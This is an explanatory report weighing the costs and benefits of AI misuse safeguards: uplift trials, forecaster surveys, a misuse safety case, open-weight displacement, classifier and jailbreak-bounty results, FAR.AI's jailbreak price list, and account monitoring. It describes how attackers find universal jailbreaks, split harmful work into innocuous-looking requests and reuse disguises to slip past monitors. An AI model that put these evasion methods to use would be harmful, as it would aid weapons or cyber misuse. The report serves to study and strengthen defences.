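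The same post recommends building safeguards before anyone has proved they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop and early use exposes their false positives. This is a reasonable argument for adding a layer whose present benefit is close to zero, since the layer would be ready if the next model provided much more uplift.

### What Anthropic's tests measured

Anthropic's claim of significant uplift doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerns a model released a year later and mostly different users. The evidence is in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the document that reports a model's tests at release. Anthropic ran several exercises on paper, most of them with an earlier version of the model that had its harmlessness training removed:

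- Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user, planned a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.
- Seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet worked on a chemical scenario. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group.
- Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease, using the model. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

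The crop exercise is the most striking because the model seems to have made up for missing expertise. But no team in that exercise worked without the model, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved. The chemistry exercise had a comparison group of three people. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could not check whether the model's biological designs would work.

The system card is more tentative than the August announcement. In it, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully sure whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as if it could, because it has no compelling evidence to the contrary. It judges the model to be close to, but below, the company's threshold for novel weapons. These judgments are a sensible basis for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but they don't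 provide a number for calculating how many it needs.

Uplift to experts may matter more than uplift to beginners. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, a beginner with a 1 percent chance gains 0.4 percentage points, while an expert with a 20 percent chance gains 8. But far fewer experts than beginners want to attack anyone, and nobody knows the ratio well enough to say which group's uplift adds more expected harm. Hong and colleagues' trial covers only beginners.

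The value of a fallback also depends on the baseline. Since August, flagged biology requests to Fable 5 have gone to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology. The fallback prevents only the harm that Fable 5 would add beyond what is possible with Opus 5. Preventing the rest depends on Opus 5's own safeguards.

### What forecasters expect safeguards to change

Trials measure laboratory skill, but a cost-benefit analysis requires an estimate of how likely a disaster is. The main source for that estimate is a Forecasting Research Institute survey, published as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

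According to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put this risk at 0.3 percent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if the weights of frontier models were also kept private, the models were protected against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA were legally required to screen their customers and orders.

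Subtracting medians gives only a rough sense of scale. In this scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of yearly risk, and the measures remove 0.85, or about nine-tenths of the increase. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the measures save at least 850 lives a year on average. At the $6.5 million per life that Stewart and Mueller use, that is worth about $5.5 billion a year.

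An AI company can't attribute the $5.5 billion to its own classifiers, because the figure covers every frontier developer in the world and includes an unknown share from DNA screening. The scenario also assumes there are no open-weight frontier models, which are the most obvious way around a closed model's safeguards, and that AI helps beginners far more than it did in Hong and colleagues' trial.

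The experts may also be unrepresentative. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that only 3 percent of the roughly 1,500 experts invited completed the survey, possibly because the invitation warned that it would take 5 to 15 hours. People willing to spend that long on the question may be more worried than their colleagues, or just more interested.

Most respondents thought that no model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The respondents had said that the yearly risk would rise to 1.5 percent if this happened. But when the institute surveyed a new group later that year, the median was 0.3 percent again. Forecasters apparently don't treat a high test score as strong evidence of danger once they have seen a model get one.

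Parry, Williams and colleagues describe that later survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were released. The median prediction was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would finish the core tasks. Virologists did worst, predicting 30 and 40 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the real figures, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

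Parry and colleagues also asked how the estimates would change if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25 percent succeeding with models and 5 percent without. The median estimate rose to only 0.7 percent, a little over twice the original. One likely reason is that the definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with how much a model helps beginners. Another is that an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

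The medians don't show how widely the respondents disagreed. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. Even if these two groups agreed on everything else, one could think a safeguard was well worth the money while the other thought it was a waste. The range narrowed after respondents saw the trial results and each other's forecasts, which is some reason to expect that more trials would narrow it further.

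### From hours of jailbreaking to expected harm

Forecasters can estimate the total risk, but they can't say how much of it a particular company's safeguards remove. The most detailed public attempt to connect safeguards to total risk is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and a "novice" attacker, who has less than $30,000 and little relevant experience but will spend more than two weeks on the attempt.

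The company first asks experts for a representative set of harmful requests. It then pays a red team, people who act as attackers, to get the assistant to fulfill them. Graders score each reply from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's). Each red-teamer's results form a curve relating the time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

Constant bans would interrupt the red team's work, so the company tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team finds out how long a banned user would need to get a new account.

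Next comes the uplift model. For any version of the assistant, the expected yearly harm is

harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after working for a time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep working. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The company calculates the harm with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. The uplift that remains despite the safeguards is the harm with the protected assistant minus the harm with no assistant.

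Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing attackers down:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests, plus extra time E(r) to get them past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker would have a 4 percent chance of success after six months with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another six months, the attacker needs a year to reach the same 4 percent, and many attackers will have given up by then.

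As a hypothetical example, suppose there are ten attempts a year. Eight last three months, two last six months, and each success does $10 billion of damage. The safeguards double the time an attacker needs.

| | Chance of success in 3 months | Chance of success in 6 months | Expected successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.018 | $180 million |
| Unprotected model | 1% | 4% | 0.16 | $1.6 billion |
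| Protected model | 0.2% | 1% | 0.036 | $360 million |

The unprotected model adds $1.42 billion of expected harm a year, and the safeguards prevent $1.24 billion of it, or 87 percent. To estimate how much harm a single layer prevents, the company would run the red-team exercise with and without that layer and compare the results.

Only part of this calculation rests on measurement:

| Input | Source |
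|---|---|
| Time needed to get requests past the safeguards | Measured with a red team, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Partly measured, then adjusted by experts for illegal methods that a red team can't use |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model | Judged by experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Chance of success with no model | Judged by experts |
| Number of attempts, attackers' persistence and damage per success | Judged by experts |

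Doubling the estimated number of attempts or the estimated damage doubles every figure in the harm column, but the share of uplift that safeguards remove stays at 87 percent. A company can therefore be more confident about that share than about its dollar value. The share still depends on how long attackers persist, which is hard to know. If all ten attackers in the example had unlimited patience, safeguards that only slow them down would prevent nothing.

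GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* splits the expert judgments into smaller questions, using a model with six parameters. These include the number of people with the intent and resources for an attack, their technical and operational success, the chance of an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Experts may find the smaller questions easier to answer, and the historical record can help with some of them, but the answers are still mostly judgments.

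Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a company can choose assumptions that err on the side of caution. Cautious assumptions suit a safety case, where the company has to show that the risk is below some limit, but they suit a cost-benefit analysis less well, because overstating the number of attacks also overstates the value of every layer.

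Another problem with the equation for the protected model is that it assumes attackers keep using the assistant however long the safeguards delay them. In practice, most attackers would give up on the assistant and use something else. Because of this assumption, very strong safeguards can push the calculated chance of success below the chance with no assistant at all. The equation would then count the safeguards as preventing attacks that never depended on the assistant.

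The safety case also covers what happens when safeguards fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work. A company that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this argument fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which probably include some cyberattacks.

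### When attackers can use another model

Terrorists have switched methods before. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) studied international terrorist attacks between 1968 and 1988. They found that after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations rose. The metal detectors therefore prevented less harm than the fall in hijackings suggests.

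The easiest switch for someone misusing AI may be to an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's checks. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. AISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

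There is no similar estimate for biology. Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven closed and open models for RAND on choosing and running specialized biology software in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). All seven could pick suitable tools for simple functions, but they did worse when the question described a realistic project. The closed models often refused when a question looked risky. So at this early step, a refusal from a closed model probably does little more than make an attacker switch to an open one.

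If open-weight models trail by about as much in biology as in cybersecurity, they will reach Fable 5's June 2026 level between October 2026 and January 2027. Even if Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 offers help available nowhere else was true when written, it could become false within months.

To add displacement to the invented example, suppose an open-weight model gives attackers a 0.5 percent chance of success in three months and a 2 percent chance in six. For them, that is worse than the unprotected frontier model but better than the protected one, so all ten switch to it. The expected harm is then $800 million a year, and the safeguards prevent $800 million instead of $1.24 billion. Attackers who switch to a weaker model succeed less often, so safeguards can still prevent a lot of harm. This is the main reply to people who say that safeguards are pointless because attackers can go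 elsewhere.

But in the same example, a new layer that doubled the evasion time again would prevent no further harm, because attackers would already be better off using the open-weight model. A company could easily miss this because the layer could still do well in red-team tests, which measure how hard the company's own model is to misuse and not what blocked users do next.

Switching also takes effort. An attacker has to find a suitable model, remove its safeguards, and rent or buy hardware to run it. Some will give up or make mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured what share do, but it is probably large among people acting on impulse and small among organized criminal groups.

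Delaying misuse is also valuable. If open-weight models take six months to catch up, safeguards that prevent $800 million of harm a year will have prevented $400 million by then, and the next frontier model starts with a new lead. The delay also gives companies with trusted access to a frontier model time to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally good tool, and those flaws stay fixed after open-weight models catch up.

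Other defenses work no matter which AI model the attacker uses. DNA screening is one, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In Clymer and colleagues' model, such measures lower the damage from an attack or its chance of success, even if the attacker never uses the protected assistant. They also reduce the harm left for the assistant's own safeguards to prevent.

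The most capable attackers may not need a substitute. In its system card, Anthropic says a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't think such states are making this a priority. If one did, refusals, classifiers and account checks wouldn't stop it, and only better security around the weights would help.

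A safeguard becomes less valuable as the model it protects gets older, because open-weight models keep improving. In AISI's tests of narrow cybersecurity tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, including Claude Opus 4.6. For such tasks, a classifier on Opus 4.6 now mostly stops attackers who can't or won't switch to an open-weight model, but it can still block legitimate users as often as it did at launch.

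## What refusals and classifiers stop, and what they cost to run

Stewart and Mueller's formula is easiest to apply to refusal training and classifiers, because researchers can attack these two layers thousands of times and count how many attacks succeed. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own products. Independent tests by AISI and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, show that some companies' safeguards are far weaker than others'.

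### How each layer reaches a decision

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a range of likely continuations. Refusal training changes those likelihoods so that, after a request for a nerve agent recipe, the reply is far more likely to begin as a refusal than as an answer. The model doesn't produce a separate verdict that the company could log or adjust. Its tendency to refuse is spread through the same billions of numbers as its knowledge of chemistry, and everything the user writes, including any story about why the request is harmless, goes into the calculation that produces the reply.

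A classifier scores text but doesn't answer the user, so the company can train it for that one task and make it stricter or looser by moving the threshold.

Keeping the classifier separate from the main model also makes repairs easier. To fix a hole in refusal training, a company has to train the main model further, which can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) gives these side effects as a reason to isolate the safety check from the model. To fix a separate classifier, the company adds examples of the new attack to the training data, retrains the classifier, checks it for misses and false alarms, and replaces the old version. In June 2026 Anthropic did all this for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, including a round of government testing, in under three weeks. Retraining is only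 part of that work, so a small fix probably takes days.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and common medications, and the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without harmlessness training then writes requests and replies for every category on both lists. Software translates and paraphrases them and disguises some as known jailbreaks, and a language model invents further attacks. Anthropic adds harmless conversations collected from contractors and trains the classifiers on the whole set. Because a machine writes most of the examples, Anthropic can turn a change in the rules into new training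 data without waiting for real misuse.

The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the finished reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold. The surrounding software has to work too. In one test, a bug let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and for a while this looked like a universal jailbreak.

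Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours in total. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it useless as a product.

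The next version had a longer list of permitted topics, recalibrated thresholds and a smaller, cheaper model behind each classifier. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds they had kept out of its training. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

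Sharma and colleagues also measured the prototype's layers one at a time, using a sample of the prompts from the bounty program:

| Layers in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The 14 percent here and the 86 percent in the other test both describe a model with refusal training alone, but they differ because the tests used different attacks. People in the bounty program had often changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unprotected model rarely gave a useful answer. For the 5,681 attempts, the researchers kept only prompts that worked on an unprotected model, so the starting rate was close to 100 percent.

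The two tests gave similar results when measured against those starting points. Refusal training stopped about one attack in eight in the first test and one in seven in the second. In both, the classifiers then stopped about 95 percent of the remaining attacks. In the formula's terms, adding the classifiers to refusal training removed a little over 80 percent of the original successes.

That figure is only a rough guide to the real reduction in risk. It counts attacks rather than harm, and it comes from fixed lists of attacks, whereas an attacker can look at what failed and try something else. It also makes refusal training look weaker than it is, because the lists leave out people who ask plainly, get a refusal and give up.

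### A successor at a fraction of the cost

Companies have a strong reason to leave out a classifier that adds 23.7 percent to the cost of every request, so Anthropic looked for ways to reuse computation the main model already does. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a single score. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

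In the 2025 study on reusing the model's computation, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe detected requests for biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the main model's size. A detector made by retraining only the main model's last layer did slightly better than a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. The test set contained about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed list of dangerous questions and about 2,500 prompts that people had aimed at another system. Nobody attacked the new detectors directly, and the researchers warn that direct attacks might succeed more often.

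*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next full system, which includes a probe. In further tests, attacks had got past the first version, partly because its output classifier judged replies without the request. The new system scores each reply together with the request. The probe screens all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5 percent or so to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the scores from both. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. The weakness of this design is that an attack the probe misses never reaches the larger classifier.

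| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Result against attackers | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |

A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on more than five of eight target questions. Anthropic used this count as its main measure for the successor, so the 4.4 percent has no direct equivalent. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 on the successor, so the older design's rate was nearly four times as high. If the successor were no stronger, testers would have expected to find 3.7, and they would have found one or none by luck about 12 percent of the time. The successor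 is probably stronger, but a single discovery is weak evidence for a fourfold improvement.

Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent came from something other than the new architecture, such as different thresholds or a different way of measuring. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic.

The saving in computing is much clearer. The successor needs 3.5 percent of the computing the older classifiers used, and 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent, which fits Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a higher figure in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, close to 5 percent of the total cost of serving some models. The gap may exist because some models still used older classifiers, or because a company runs several at once. Anthropic's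 *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model through its answers, and for frontier AI development, in addition to the standard ones for chemical and biological weapons.

These differences matter a great deal in the formula. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year running its models, and classifiers remove 80 percent of the risk of a $10 billion attack. Counting only computing, the break-even probability is C / ($10 billion × 0.8):

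| Classifiers' share of running costs | Yearly cost | Break-even probability (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | $237 million | 3% |
| 5% | $50 million | 0.6% |
| 1% | $10 million | 0.1% |

At 1 percent, the added computing cost is no longer a serious argument against a classifier that guards against catastrophes. The legitimate work the classifier blocks may well be a bigger loss.

### Cost to break

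The success rate per attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. At 4.4 percent per attempt, someone making 50 unrelated attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true chance is lower, but nobody knows by how much. AISI and FAR.AI therefore measure how much time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak. That measure is closer to the input for Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, because the model treats safeguards as a delay.

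AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier one, using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours and a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and finding them usually took much less time outside biology.

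More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's successor system took 30 hours, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours, most of them without success. An attacker who doesn't know in advance whether they will be as lucky should plan for something closer to the total. At $50 an hour, the total comes to about $87,000 of labor for a jailbreak that still didn't answer every question.

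Better attackers can greatly lower that figure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Any estimate of what it takes to break a safeguard therefore applies only to a particular kind of attacker at a particular time.

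### FAR.AI's price list

The widest comparison between companies is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. In July 2026 they reported how well four companies' flagship models resisted 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

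Each combination first had to work on at least half of a small set of harmful requests in one of five fields: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Those that did were tested on a larger set and then on a full set of 72 requests per field. Timm and colleagues counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the full set in at least one field.

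| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

About 1 in 16 random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, as did 77 percent of the expert's. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any model, so an attacker who concentrated on Grok could probably do better. These rates may be too low, because the automated graders missed about 24 percent of the successes that human reviewers identified, but counted only 2 percent of failures as successes.

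The average cost is total spending on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but must confirm that it is reliable, so Timm and colleagues also modeled a person who tries each combination on eight requests, then tests the promising combinations on about 100. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, this person would spend $206, or $954 without the quick first check. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for the same model and field. The cost varies about fortyfold depending on how it is defined, but the order of the models stays the same.

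The technical report doesn't support the announcement's further claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field. The report counts jailbreaks that worked in at least one field, and random search found none that worked in biology on any of the four models, including Grok. This fits AISI's finding that companies defend biology best.

### What "more than $14,200" means

For models where no universal jailbreak was found, Timm and colleagues give a lower bound of about $14,200 on the cost of finding one. They use the statistical rule of thumb that if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. If 1,000 combinations all fail, at most about 0.3 percent of such combinations work, so an attacker would have to try at least 330 or so on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives the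 bound.

The bound measures how much testing FAR.AI did, not how strong a model is. Grok 4.5 has the same bound for biology as Fable 5 has for every field. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many combinations and all had failed, the bound would be about ten times higher for the same models. The true cost could be $15,000 or unlimited.

The $14,200 bound may also be too high for a careful attacker. It is the same with or without the quick first check, even though that check cut the estimated cost on Grok and Gemini by a factor of roughly five to eleven. An attacker who dropped bad combinations after eight requests could presumably work through 330 combinations for much less.

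The test left out adaptive attacks, such as AISI's automated technique, in which the attacker watches how the model responds and adjusts. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the strongest systems but would have cost too much to run at this scale. The test also covered only chat-style exchanges, not models working as agents with tools. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. So a model that fails it has weak safeguards, but a model that passes may also have weak ones. Anthropic judges in the system card that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

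The graders also didn't check whether the answers were correct. This used to matter more, because attacks that got past a classifier could make the model worse at its task. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this drop disappears as models become more capable, so companies shouldn't count on it.

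Another ranking, by the security company F5, gives some support to FAR.AI's order. In August, F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. A later snapshot of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third. This suggests that a company's position can change within months, though F5 uses its own tests, so the result doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would resist FAR.AI's attacks.

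### Whom the price keeps out

The same classifier can remove most of the risk from one kind of attacker and almost none from another.

**A casual misuser**, who asks on impulse and has no special skills, mostly fails even without a classifier. Timm and colleagues sent each harmful request ten times with no jailbreak, and all the models, including the two weakest, refused almost every request about chemistry and explosives. A classifier adds little against this person unless somebody else has published a working jailbreak, which anyone can copy until the company fixes the hole. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because companies fix these holes, so for casual misuse the speed of repair probably matters more than the effort needed to find a jailbreak.

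Classifiers should make the most difference against **a determined individual**. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000 and more than two weeks to spend. That person could easily pay $58 or $278, and could even afford $14,200, but lacks skill. FAR.AI's prices cover only the use of the model and assume that the attacker already has its software for combining techniques and grading replies. A beginner would have to build something similar or search by hand, and often couldn't tell a correct technical answer from a wrong one.

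The search is also easy to notice, because trying 330 combinations on eight requests each means sending about 2,600 harmful requests to a company that keeps records. If the company closes the account after the first few dozen, the search costs far more than $14,200.

**A state** can hire experts, automate the search and open as many accounts as it needs. AISI, a government body, broke every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and one of the hardest took little more than seven hours of expert work. An intelligence agency could easily afford that, or $14,200, or even the $87,000 of labor in Anthropic's bounty program. A classifier may slow such an attacker down for a day or a week, but it probably does almost nothing to reduce the risk from a determined state.

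## What account monitoring and identity checks add

An attacker gets a new chance to evade a classifier with every request, but account monitoring adds each request to a record that the company can search. Identity checks add evidence about the person making the requests.

### What a history reveals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, gives several examples of harmful work split into harmless-looking pieces. An Iranian user was building malware to spy on other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did worse when the user broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks spread over smaller sessions. A Russian procurement manager asked for price quotes, supplier lists and tender documents, none of which looks suspicious alone. But the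 manager also had Claude write briefings describing the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

Some operations can be detected only by their volume. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as users of its dating apps, with instructions that resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot. Over two weeks, investigators found more than 4,700 of these fake users talking to at least 25,000 real people. Some jailbreaks also depend on volume. Anthropic gives the example of sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work.

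Monitoring can also connect accounts through shared payment details, internet addresses or habits. Anthropic traced one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of copying Claude's abilities by training its own models on Claude's answers. It is harder to detect that several people are using one account. One account that produced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anyone who read its history as one person's work would have seen false patterns and might have missed real ones.

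### From flag to ban

No company can have people read everything, so monitoring usually begins with an automatic flag. A language model can then summarize the account's history, and a human reviewer decides whether to warn the user, ban the account or report the case to the authorities.

A blocked request can also start an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators looked further because the research was to take place at a military institute, and they found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

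Misuse is rare, so most classifier flags are false alarms. This is a bigger problem in account monitoring because a person has to read each flag. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 99 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest will produce 99 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

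A second check can help greatly if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. The table shows the effect of adding a check that catches 90 percent of the malicious conversations that reach it, assuming a reviewer spends ten minutes on each remaining flag.

| | Malicious conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 16,700 hours |
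| With an independent check that wrongly flags 1% | 89 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 180 hours |
| With a check that repeats half of the detector's false alarms | 89 | 50,000 | 1 in 560 | 8,300 hours |

The independent check misses ten malicious conversations but cuts the reviewers' time by about 99 percent. The third row shows what a company might get from running a second model over the same text, since both models are likely to flag a virologist's question. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as who pays for the account or what else it does, should be closer to independent.

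Judging whole accounts also helps. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written by an AI safety group when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, assumes that a would-be bioterrorist needs at least 100 answers. If monitoring catches each harmful request with a probability of only 5 percent, the chance of catching the person before the last answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent

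Honest users are also more likely to be flagged as they send more requests. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per request, somebody who sends 100 innocent requests has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one flag. A company that monitors accounts can wait for three flags before acting, which isn't possible with a classifier that checks each request separately. Waiting cuts the honest user's risk to 0.015 percent, or about one user in 6,700, while the chance of catching the attacker falls only to 88 percent.

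These figures assume that requests are independent, but an attacker who finds a disguise that works will reuse it. In the extreme case, monitoring catches 5 percent of attackers on their first request and never catches the rest. A 5 percent detection rate per request can therefore mean anything from a 5 to a 99.4 percent chance of catching an attacker. Redwood Research suggests using several different monitors and paraphrasing or omitting random parts of the text before it reaches them, so that an attacker can't rely on one disguise.

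Redwood Research also considers what happens if many people try. If 200 attackers each have a 99.4 percent chance of being caught, about one gets through. Redwood suggests that a company with more than three open FBI investigations into attempted bioweapons should either shut down the service or make monitoring much more reliable.

### Harm that takes months and harm that takes minutes

The value of a ban depends on how much more help the attacker needs. Suppose reviewers have a 10 percent chance each day of finding a malicious account. They will find 99.8 percent of attackers who need 60 days of help to do any damage, but only about 1 percent of those who need three hours.

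Both kinds of attacker appear in Anthropic's report. One researcher, using Claude from a country where it isn't available, spent weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and the plan was still at a very early stage. Anthropic doesn't say that this person meant harm, but someone who did would still have had a lot of work left. By contrast, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a ban the next morning would not have helped that victim. Another affiliate took login tokens for more than 40 companies' networks in about 34 hours.

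Account monitoring might still protect later victims. Redwood Research notes that thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model adds to cybercrime mainly by making the work cheaper. It estimates that keeping criminal requests below 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million. Monitoring that closes accounts after a few days could therefore be useful against a gang that plans to rob hundreds of companies, but nearly useless against someone with one target.

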